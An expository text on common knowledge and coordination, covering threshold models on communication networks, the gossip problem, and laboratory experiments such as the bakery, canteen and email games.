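Suppose Ann, Bob, Clare and Daniel each have a threshold of three. They form a square, in which Ann and Clare each talk to Bob and Daniel but not to each other. Ann knows that she, Bob and Daniel would be enough. But she does not know Clare's threshold, and for all she knows, Clare would never join. Bob does not talk to Daniel, so he would then know of only one willing person besides himself, and he would stay at home. Ann therefore cannot count on Bob or, for the same reason, on Daniel. All four stay at home, although each of them knows that enough people are willing.

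If one link moves, so that Ann talks to Clare instead of Daniel, then Ann, Bob and Clare form a triangle, and Daniel talks only to Clare. Each person in the triangle knows the thresholds of the other two and knows that they talk to each other. It is therefore common knowledge among the three that all of them are willing, and they join. Daniel knows only about Clare and stays at home.

*Play on networks 3* (2005), a set of lecture notes, gives two efficient ways to bring Daniel in. He can listen to all three people in the triangle without telling them anything. Or he can talk to Bob as well as Clare, which makes a second triangle that shares a side with the first.

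The members also have to know who talks to whom. *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks* (Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues, 2018) derives predictions from Chwe's model for groups of five and tests them on people. When all five talk to one another and each wants at least three others to join, they should all join if everyone can see the entire network. If each can see only her own links, they should stay out, because nobody can tell whether the other four talk to one another.

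### Hierarchies of cliques

A *clique* is a group in which everyone talks to everyone else. Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, asks which networks have no unnecessary links and let everyone join whenever all are willing, whatever they believed about one another beforehand. He proves that all such networks are hierarchies of cliques. Members of a leading clique rely only on one another. Members of the next clique hear from one another and from everyone in the leading clique, and so on down to the last clique to join. Links between cliques run in one direction because leaders do not need to hear from their followers. The network therefore informs each clique about the earlier ones and creates common knowledge within each clique.

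An example in the same lecture notes has twelve people with thresholds of 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 9, 9 and 9. The person with a threshold of 1 will join anyway, and the two 3s hear from that person and from each other. The four 4s form a leading clique. The two 6s hear from the 4s and from each other, making a group of six. The three 9s hear from the 4s, the 6s and one another, making a group of nine. This takes 50 one-way reports, whereas having all twelve tell one another would take 132.

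An organiser who designs such a network has to know everyone's threshold. *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game* (De Jaegher, 2009) shows why with an example of ten people whose thresholds are 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10. The two people with threshold 2 can start by talking to each other, and the others can then join in order of threshold, each listening to everyone who joined before them. This takes 46 one-way reports. If one of the first two actually has a threshold of 10, no group smaller than ten can start, so all ten have to talk to one another, which takes 90 reports.

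Chwe (1996) argues that classic "bandwagon" models, in which each person joins after seeing enough others join, exaggerate this fragility. In his 1999 paper, he considers thirty people, two with each threshold from 1 to 15. If news travels only from earlier joiners to later ones, raising the two lowest thresholds from 1 to 2 stops everyone, because nobody will go first. Two people with thresholds of 2 who talk to each other avoid this problem, because they can decide to go together.

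De Jaegher looks for a pattern that an organiser could use without knowing each person's threshold. He proposes a committee with as many members as the highest threshold in the group. The members all talk to one another, and everyone else hears from all of them. Anyone can sit on the committee. For ten people whose highest threshold is 4, this takes 36 one-way reports, compared with 90 if everyone told everyone else.

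The committee works because it makes everyone as cautious as the most cautious person. Someone with a threshold of 2 who listens to a committee of four has to hear from all four members, because each will act only if the other three are willing too. As a result, if even one of the ten people needs everyone else to act, the committee has to include the whole group and saves no messages.

Lost messages also make cliques harder to use than Chwe's model suggests. Suppose Ann, Bob and Clare each need to hear from both of the others, and each message has the usual 0.1 chance of getting lost. When Ann has heard from both, the other four messages also have to arrive, so she is only 0.9⁴ = 66% sure that Bob and Clare have heard enough. If everyone sends each message twice, she is 96% sure.

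Chwe's 1999 simulations also bear on whom to recruit. Strong ties, which join people with friends in common, work better when thresholds are low, while weak ties, which join distant acquaintances, work better when thresholds are high. A plausible explanation is that strong ties quickly create small groups who know about one another but take longer to bring a large number of people together.

### Posts that friends can read

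In Chwe's model, the square failed to act because Bob could not hear what Daniel told Ann. *Collective Action Through Common Knowledge Using A Facebook Model* (Korkmaz, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2014) studies a network where people post their thresholds on their friends' walls, and all of those friends' friends can read them. Bob and Daniel both post on Ann's and Clare's walls, so each can read what the other wrote. Ann and Clare can likewise read each other's posts on Bob's and Daniel's walls. All four now have common knowledge that everyone is willing, so they all join.

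Korkmaz and colleagues prove that a group shares common knowledge of its thresholds in this way if and only if it contains a *complete bipartite* network, meaning that its members can be split into two sides, with everyone on one side a friend of everyone on the other. In the square, the sides are Ann and Clare, and Bob and Daniel. A star also qualifies, with the person in the middle as one side and that person's wall serving as the group's noticeboard. Six people in a star need only five friendships, compared with fifteen in a clique.

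This result assumes that people know only the part of the network they can see on the walls. This matters when, for example, five people form a ring and each has a threshold of four. Everyone can read everyone else's threshold, but Ann cannot see that the two people furthest from her are friends, so she does not know whether they know enough to join. The others are in the same position, so nobody joins. If the ring were common knowledge, all five would join.

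Rearranging the same five friendships can solve the problem without telling anyone more about the network. Suppose four people form a square, and a fifth is friends with one of them. The fifth person and the person at the opposite corner from that friend cannot read each other's posts, but each belongs to a group of four with common knowledge, so all five join.

### How many private calls it takes

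People who have no wall or meeting to use can call one another in pairs. Suppose each of n people has one piece of news, such as the dates she is free, and two people on a call always tell each other everything they have heard. Mathematicians call this the gossip problem. *You can only be lucky once* (van Ditmarsch and Gattinger, 2024) determines how many calls a group of four or more needs to reach different levels of knowledge. It assumes that people pass on only the news, not who else has it, and that each person is aware only of her own calls.

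| Goal | Fewest calls | 4 people | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has all the news | 2n − 4 | 4 | 16 | 196 |
| Someone knows that everyone has it | 2n − 3 | 5 | 17 | 197 |
| Everyone knows that everyone has it | n − 2 + n(n − 1)/2 | 8 | 53 | 5,048 |
| Everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone has it | Impossible | – | – | – |

Four people can share all their news in four calls. Ann calls Bob, and Clare calls Daniel. Then Ann calls Clare, and Bob calls Daniel. In a larger group, everyone else calls Ann before these four calls, and she calls them back afterward.

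If time may run out before the last call, a simpler pattern is better. *Greedy Gossiping* (2025) proves that when n people make fewer than 2n − 4 calls, they learn the most in total if everyone else calls one person in turn and that person then calls them back. With ten people, there are 100 combinations of a person and a piece of news, and this pattern covers 64 of them after nine calls and 85 after twelve. It needs 17 calls for everyone to learn everything, one more than the minimum.

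The third goal is much more expensive because every pair has to speak at a time when both end the call with all the news. One might hope to save some of these calls, since a person can sometimes work out that somebody has all the news without speaking to them again. Van Ditmarsch and Gattinger call this a lucky call, and give this example:

1. Ann calls Bob.
2. Clare calls Daniel.
3. Bob calls Daniel, and both now have all the news.
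4. Ann calls Daniel and finds that he already has everything. He must have got the rest from Bob or Clare, who would then have everything too.
5. Ann calls Clare and finds that she does not have everything, so it must have been Bob.

Ann now knows that all four have all the news, although she has not spoken to Bob since the first call. But Bob still needs to speak to her to find out that she has all the news, so her luck does not reduce the total number of calls. The paper also proves that nobody can be lucky more than once.

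The fourth goal is out of reach because calls stop being informative too soon. Suppose the four people share their news in four calls as before, and then Ann calls Daniel, Bob calls Clare, and Ann calls Bob. Ann and Bob now both know that everyone has all the news. But Ann cannot tell that Bob and Clare have spoken, because their call gave neither of them any news. If they had not spoken, Bob could not be sure that Clare had all the news. Every later call would be between people who already had all the news, so it would sound the same to Ann whether or not Bob had spoken to Clare.

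These minimums also assume that nobody mishears. Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols*, allow for one mistake in one call, which turns a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. Someone who has heard a piece of news only once cannot know that it is right, even if it is, because hers may have been the faulty call. Without anyone in charge, people can find and correct the mistake by comparing versions, but in the paper's examples this takes more calls.

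Callers can reach any level if they also tell each other who knows what. *Simple epistemic planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2016) shows that each further level then takes only n − 2 more calls. Ten people can all know that everyone has the news after 24 calls instead of 53. They can reach the next level, which is impossible without sharing who knows what, after 32. The paper gives a joint contract as an example of why a group might want this, since a firm may not want to spend money on the project until it knows that all the others know that everyone has agreed.

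One-way messages such as emails can do almost as well as calls if people send them in the right order. Ann writes to Bob, Bob to Clare, and so on down a line, each adding their own news, until the last person has all of it. The last person then starts a second series of messages back up the line. When it reaches Ann, everyone has all the news, and Ann knows that they do. A third series down the line tells everyone else this. With ten people, the three series take 27 emails. Each further series adds another level of knowledge about what the others know.

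Cooper and colleagues assume that all these emails arrive. If each email has a 0.1 probability of being lost, the chance that all 27 arrive is only 6%. Sending each email three times raises that chance to 97%. A single call with all ten people would create every level of knowledge at once.

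## Checking the reasoning against what people do

The plans in the previous sections work for people who draw the right conclusions from how a message arrived, follow one another's reasoning and act when the odds are good enough. Psychologists and economists have tested each of these assumptions on volunteers, mostly online and for small sums. People are quite good at telling a public announcement from a private message. They are much worse at telling apart the cases in between, and they often try to act together when, according to the theory, they should stay out.

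### Loudspeakers and messengers

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, asked participants to imagine running a bakery. The baker can make dinner rolls for a fixed profit or join the butcher in making hot dogs. Hot dogs pay more if their price is high and the butcher joins too, but a baker who tries it alone earns nothing. All the participants learned that the price was high, but they differed in how they learned it and what they could tell about the butcher. The four experiments had 1,033 participants in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

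More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the price than when a messenger had brought it. Peters and colleagues repeated the study in 2019, with these results:

| Condition | What the baker learns about the butcher | Share who tried to work together |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The messenger has not seen him today | 39% |
| Secondary | He knows the price, but not that the baker knows it | 43% |
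| Tertiary | He will hear the price and that the baker knows it, but not that the baker expects him to hear | 55% |
| Common | The loudspeaker told them both | 70% |

The differences are too large to put down to chance, though the replication excluded more people (345) than it kept (247).

The four rows come in the order the theory predicts, but the figures differ from its predictions. In the version that Krafft and colleagues analyse, joining pays 1.1 if the butcher joins too and 0 if he doesn't, while dinner rolls pay 1 whatever he does. A baker should join only if she is at least 91% sure of him (1/1.1). A private message alone gives her no reason to be that sure. Even after the loudspeaker, a baker whose partner joined 70% of the time would earn 0.77 on average by joining, less than she would make from dinner rolls.

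An announcement might also prompt people to act without thinking about what others know. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without reasoning about one another. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) use this example in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* to explain why they asked people about beliefs instead of actions.

In their first study, 60 participants read short stories about two people called Edward and Sally. In one, a car crashes in front of their shared garden. In the public version, they are both in the garden when it happens. In another, Edward is there alone, and Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and that Edward saw it. Participants then rated, on a scale up to 100, how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts. These ranged from the simple thought that a car had crashed to thoughts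 about what Sally knew he knew, with up to six levels of knowledge, one inside another.

When the crash was public, the average rating was 88 for the crash itself and 76, 74 and 73 for thoughts with two, four and six levels. Participants therefore lost little confidence as the thoughts became harder to follow. They gave much lower ratings when Edward had no grounds for the thought.

De Freitas and colleagues also tried a sentence with eighteen levels, which was too complex to follow. Participants sided with one of three commentators, who all found the sentence difficult. The first thought that Edward and Sally would know such things however long the sentence became, the second thought that they would not, and the third had no idea. When the event was public, 63% sided with the first commentator. In a second study, where 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards noticing a coffee spill,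 the figure was 89%. This is close to David Lewis's view that people have a basis from which they could derive the endless list, whether or not they ever do.

The participants also saw shared knowledge where there was none. When each guard had watched the spill from behind a bookcase, unable to see the other, participants still rated beliefs about what the other guard knew at 30 to 36, and 17.5% agreed that the guards had reason to believe all eighteen levels. This might be a sensible guess about real colleagues, who often find out about each other in ways that a story leaves out, but participants knew that these guards did not communicate. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the experiment. They assumed a level of belief that their story did not support, until the third noticed.

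Both studies were small, and participants had nothing to lose by being wrong. The results support the idea that people use the channel to judge who else has heard the news, and they suggest that someone who hears it privately is likely to overestimate somewhat how public it was.

### Four rules for the baker

Krafft and colleagues asked what kind of reasoning would produce the choices in the bakery data. Their model starts with a 25% chance that the price is high. The messenger has a 50% chance of visiting each merchant and, when he visits one, a 50% chance of mentioning what he is telling the other. The model calculates everything else from these probabilities.

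In the private condition, the baker knows that the butcher has heard nothing. The butcher gives a high price a probability of only 0.25, so a high price can be at most common 0.25-belief. In the secondary condition, the butcher knows the price but thinks there is only an even chance that the baker has heard it too. In the tertiary condition, he knows that the baker has heard it, but thinks there is only an even chance that the baker knows he was going to hear. The strength of common belief is that of the weakest belief at any level, so it is 0.5 in both the secondary and tertiary conditions, even though the doubt is one level higher in the tertiary. It is 1 after the loudspeaker announcement.

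Krafft and colleagues compared four rules that a baker might follow. Under the first, she joins if the strongest common q-belief is above the threshold of 0.91. Under the second, she does what is best against someone who looks only at the price. The other two rely on probability matching, in which people who think an option has a 60% chance of being the best choose it 60% of the time. Under the third rule, the baker reasons three steps ahead and joins with the probability that the price is high and the butcher joins. Under the fourth, she joins with a probability equal to the strongest common q-belief. Their equations give the following predictions, shown beside the results of the replication.

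| | Private | Secondary | Tertiary | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common q-belief above the threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One step of reasoning, best choice | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three steps of reasoning, matching | 2% | 53% | 81% | 100% |
| Matching on common q-belief | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Participants in the replication | 39% | 43% | 55% | 70% |

The fourth rule came closest to the original data, largely because those participants had joined about equally often in the two middle conditions. Krafft and colleagues found no version of step-by-step reasoning that reproduced this result and still fit the other two conditions well. In the replication, the middle conditions differed by 12 percentage points, but with about sixty people in each, chance alone could easily produce that gap. The fourth rule also fits the replication best of the four, although it predicts far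 too much joining in the loudspeaker condition.

This is weaker support for common q-belief than it looks. Krafft and colleagues had only four numbers to fit. They set the chance of a high price at 25% because that fitted better than 50%, and of two readings of the private condition they chose the one that fitted better. The third rule did nearly as well on the original data. Krafft and colleagues call the results only suggestive.

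The rules that fit best also do not depend on the payoffs, although in theory people should become more cautious as the loss from acting alone grows. When Thomas and colleagues changed the payoffs in their two-person experiments, participants joined about as often as before. Because the scenarios were imaginary, people may have had little reason to think about the amounts, and a baker with her own money at stake might be more careful. Participants may also have each had a sharp threshold but read the story in different ways, which would make the group look as if it were matching probabilities.

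Whatever the cause, Ann's best choice depends on what her partners actually do. Krafft and colleagues simulated a computer agent that predicted its human partner would follow the fourth rule and chose the action with the best payoff given that prediction. It did well both when the risk was low and when it was high. Among agents with simpler rules, one that joined whenever it knew of the opportunity did well only when the risk was low, and one that also waited until its partner knew did well only when the risk was high. By the same reasoning, if Ann's partners were like the people in the replication, she should stay out even after a public announcement, because 70% is below her threshold of 0.8.

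### How many steps people follow

The messy diners at the barbecue could work out that their own faces were messy only by reasoning about one another's reasoning. In *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, Bayer and Renou (2016) turned the puzzle into a computerised game to measure how many steps of such reasoning people can follow when doubts about others' rationality are set aside. Participants managed two or three steps on average. Bayer and Renou note that this is better than earlier studies suggested, because people who doubt other players' reasoning can appear unable to reason themselves. Most people would still be unable to solve the puzzle with ten messy diners.

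In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) studied what people do when the chain is longer than that. In their game, two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, at some time from 8:10 to 9:10. Each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting for coffee in the canteen, and almost as well by both going straight to their offices. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to her office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to her office, both lose heavily.

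Someone who arrives at 8:10 knows that her colleague will arrive at 8:20. But a colleague who arrives at 8:20 can't rule out that she will arrive at 8:30, someone who arrives at 8:30 can't rule out that the other will arrive at 8:40, and so on up to 9:00. Arriving earlier adds levels of knowledge that there is time for coffee, as each delivered message did in the electronic mail game, but that fact never becomes common knowledge.

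Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people online, who played up to ten rounds for a bonus of $10. They also recruited 122 Danish students of artificial intelligence, who played up to thirty rounds for no money. After each choice, players said how certain they were that their colleague had made the same choice. A player who said "very certain" lost one cent if both went to the canteen, two cents if both went to their offices and $9.21 if they split up. Players who reported less certainty lost more when the choices matched and less when they didn't.

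Almost everyone who arrived well before nine chose the canteen, as did about 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 and about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When either player arrived at 8:50, almost half the pairs chose different places. Online players kept an average of $2.36 of their bonus, and more than half lost all of it. Two players who always went to their offices, and said they were very certain of it, would each have kept $9.80.

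Bolander and colleagues conclude that people should go to the canteen only when it is common knowledge that there is time, which in this game means never. That is good advice for a pair who can agree on a plan beforehand, but these players could not. A player also loses just as much by sitting in her office while her colleague waits in the canteen as she does the other way round. Both choices are therefore risky, as they were when Ann and Bob shared the loss from a failed attempt. For a player who says that she is very certain, the canteen is the better choice if her colleague will be there with probability p and

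9.20 × p ≥ 9.19 × (1 − p),

which means a threshold just under one half. Someone who arrives at 8:50 gives an even chance to her colleague's arriving at 8:40, so if everyone with time for coffee goes to the canteen, she is right to go too. Going to the canteen whenever one arrives before nine is therefore an equilibrium. A player who knows that most others do this, and goes to her office at 8:20 anyway, is likely to lose $9.21.

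The players' more obvious mistake was overconfidence. Those who arrived at 8:40 felt fairly sure of meeting their colleague. But half the time the colleague would arrive at 8:50, and people arriving then chose the canteen only half the time, so about one attempt in four would fail. At those odds, saying "very certain" costs an average of $2.31 a round, while saying "slightly certain", which the game counts as a probability of 0.625, costs $0.84. Two players who always went to the canteen before nine and admitted to being very uncertain at 8:50 and 9:00 would lose about $0.41 a round on average, compared with the $1.59 the online players lost.

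Experience helped little, and choices at 8:40 and 8:50 hardly changed over the rounds. Online players who had just lost money chose the canteen a little less often, but this only shifted the failures to earlier arrival times. In the electronic mail game, the same process continues until everyone stays out, but here it stopped after about one step.

After the game, the researchers asked players to name a time at which it would be safe to go to the canteen if they could agree on one in advance. About three-quarters named a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4% gave the correct answer, that no such time exists. In addition, 89% said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that there was time for coffee. The 89% figure is hard to trust because the question explained common knowledge with the phrase "that is, you both arrived before 9:00 am", and someone who arrives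 at 8:10 can be certain of that. The answers about a safe time are better evidence that players mistook a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge.

### Replies and advice

The canteen game leaves out messages, so it cannot show how people treat a confirmation. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, ran several versions of the electronic mail game in a laboratory. They focused mainly on Binmore and Samuelson's variants, which let players choose whether to send messages or made messages costly. In theory, these changes should lead players to attend to the messages they exchange. Kawagoe and Takizawa found little sign of this, and in some cases found the opposite.

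The experiment gives no reason to think that strangers who can choose their own messages will, without help, settle on a short exchange such as Ann's message and one confirmation. It doesn't rule that out either, because the altered game has many equilibria. Ann does better to tell Bob which messages to expect and what she will take them to mean.

Advice has a similar weakness. In *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013), people played thirteen rounds of a weak-link game with changing partners. Both players choose a number, and the lower of the two determines how well they can do. Both gain most if they each choose 7, but choosing 7 is a mistake if the partner chooses a low number. After a few practice rounds, the experimenters advised players to choose 7 and varied how much each knew about who else had seen the advice. In one version, the advice appeared on every player's screen,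 but nobody could be sure that the others had seen it too.

Korkmaz and colleagues, summarising the six experiments in the series, report that under some conditions people coordinated more often with two levels of knowledge than with common knowledge. The theory of common q-belief explains why knowing more need not help, but not why knowing less would. Players can all know that everyone has heard the advice to choose 7 and still doubt that the others will follow it, particularly if they played low numbers during the practice rounds. Ann and Bob had the same problem on the bus, even when their eyes had met.

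### Who talks to whom

In Chwe's model, people also need to know whether their neighbours talk to one another. Korkmaz and colleagues tested this with 165 people recruited online. Each participant made a series of choices as one of five members of a group, without feedback between rounds. Staying out paid 50 units. Joining paid 150 if enough others joined and nothing if they did not. Members with a low threshold needed one other person to join, and those with a high threshold needed three. Participants did not know that the other four members were computer programs that followed Chwe's predictions.

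In the simplest comparison, each participant was linked to the other four and could see their thresholds. Some could also see that the group was a clique, meaning the other four were linked to one another too. The rest saw only their own links. Chwe's model predicts that participants with a high threshold will join only if they can see the whole clique.

| Threshold and view of the clique | Prediction | Share who joined without messages | Effect of messages |
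|---|---|---|---|
| High, own links only | 0% | 59–79% | Fewer joined |
| High, whole network | 100% | 61–79% | More joined |
| Low, own links only, and the others all have high thresholds | 0% | 86% | Fell to 18% |
| Low, whole network | 100% | 79–95% | Rose to 98–100% |

Seeing who talked to whom made no measurable difference to people with high thresholds, who joined about two-thirds of the time either way. This is the most direct test here of whether people use the shape of a network to work out what others know, and they seem not to have used it. In a pilot survey by Korkmaz and colleagues, most participants said they had considered their own threshold, their friends' thresholds and their network, but evidently this did not lead them to ask what their friends could see.

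Messages moved people's choices towards the predictions by making the reasoning unnecessary. Before deciding, members could tell their neighbours whether they would take part, and the programs always told the truth. Someone who reads that all four of the others will stay out does not need to work out why. Messages therefore reduced participation whenever the theory predicted that people would stay out, as in a ring or a star where everyone had a high threshold. An organiser who lets people talk may discourage them from acting, because they learn how many of the others are unwilling.

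Korkmaz and colleagues regard the high participation as a kind of unrealistic optimism. That is fair when the other group members are programs, but not necessarily when they are people. With these payoffs, joining is worthwhile for anyone at least one-third (50/150) confident that enough others will join. If four other people each joined 59% of the time, the lowest rate among participants with high thresholds, at least three of them would join 46% of the time. A group of five such people would therefore have gained on average by ignoring the theory.

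The study then simulates this behaviour in two real networks, one of 769 high-school students and one of 2,448. Although people in the simulations joined only with the probabilities observed in the experiment, almost as many joined as when everyone followed the theory exactly, because many people belong to several cliques. Someone who joins with probability 0.64 when one clique is ready would join with probability 0.87 given two independent chances, and 0.95 given three. But the chances are probably not independent, because a person who is too cautious to join with one group of friends may be just as cautious with the next, so the simulations are likely to overestimate how many people would join.

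### Chat and single letters

The messages in that experiment were fixed phrases. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering*, compared fixed messages with free conversation in groups of eight. Everyone had links to four others and played with one of them, chosen at random. Each player picked A, B or C, with the following payoffs, hers first:

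| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She plays A** | 70, 70 | 80, 0 | 110, 0 |
| **She plays B** | 0, 80 | 90, 90 | 110, 0 |
| **She plays C** | 0, 110 | 0, 110 | 100, 100 |

Two players earn the most in total when both play C. But C is never the best choice for a player who cares only about her own payoff. If her partner plays C, she gets 110 from A or B and 100 from C. Standard theory therefore predicts that nobody will play C, whatever anyone says beforehand.

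The groups played forty rounds. Before each round, some could chat freely with their neighbours for 90 seconds, some could send only a letter showing what they meant to play, and some could not communicate. People in all three conditions tried C at first. Groups with no communication soon stopped playing it, and sending letters only delayed this slightly. With free chat, players reached the best joint outcome well over 90% of the time, compared with less than 20% in the other conditions.

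Letters failed only in the networks. When Charness and colleagues had pairs play the same game outside a network, letters raised cooperation well above the level without communication. They suggest that the complexity of the network may be responsible. They also found that players had better reason to believe chat than letters, judging by whether earlier messages had turned out to be true. Players' beliefs about what their neighbours have heard offer a further explanation. In a pair, Bob's letter tells Ann what he intends, and she is his only neighbour. In a network, three other neighbours also send him letters that Ann may never see, and any of them might change his mind. In a chat, he can tell her what they have said.

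This experiment is better evidence about whether people keep promises than about what they believe about who has heard. A player who expects her partner to play C earns 10 less by playing C too, so confidence that everyone had heard the plan would not have been enough for a group to succeed. Its members must also have cared about one another's earnings or about keeping their word.

Charness and colleagues also varied whether a player's neighbours had links to one another. Without communication, groups did slightly better when neighbours were connected, as in several earlier experiments. With free chat, they did slightly better when no two neighbours were connected. With eight people and four links each, this is possible only if they form two sides of four and everyone is linked to all four people on the other side. Ann's message then reaches four people who can pass it on to everyone on her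 own side, whereas in a close-knit network some of the people she tells would tell only each other. In their data, as in their model of how messages spread, proposals travelled faster when neighbours were not connected. With only 90 seconds to talk, that speed helped groups slightly more than links between neighbours did.
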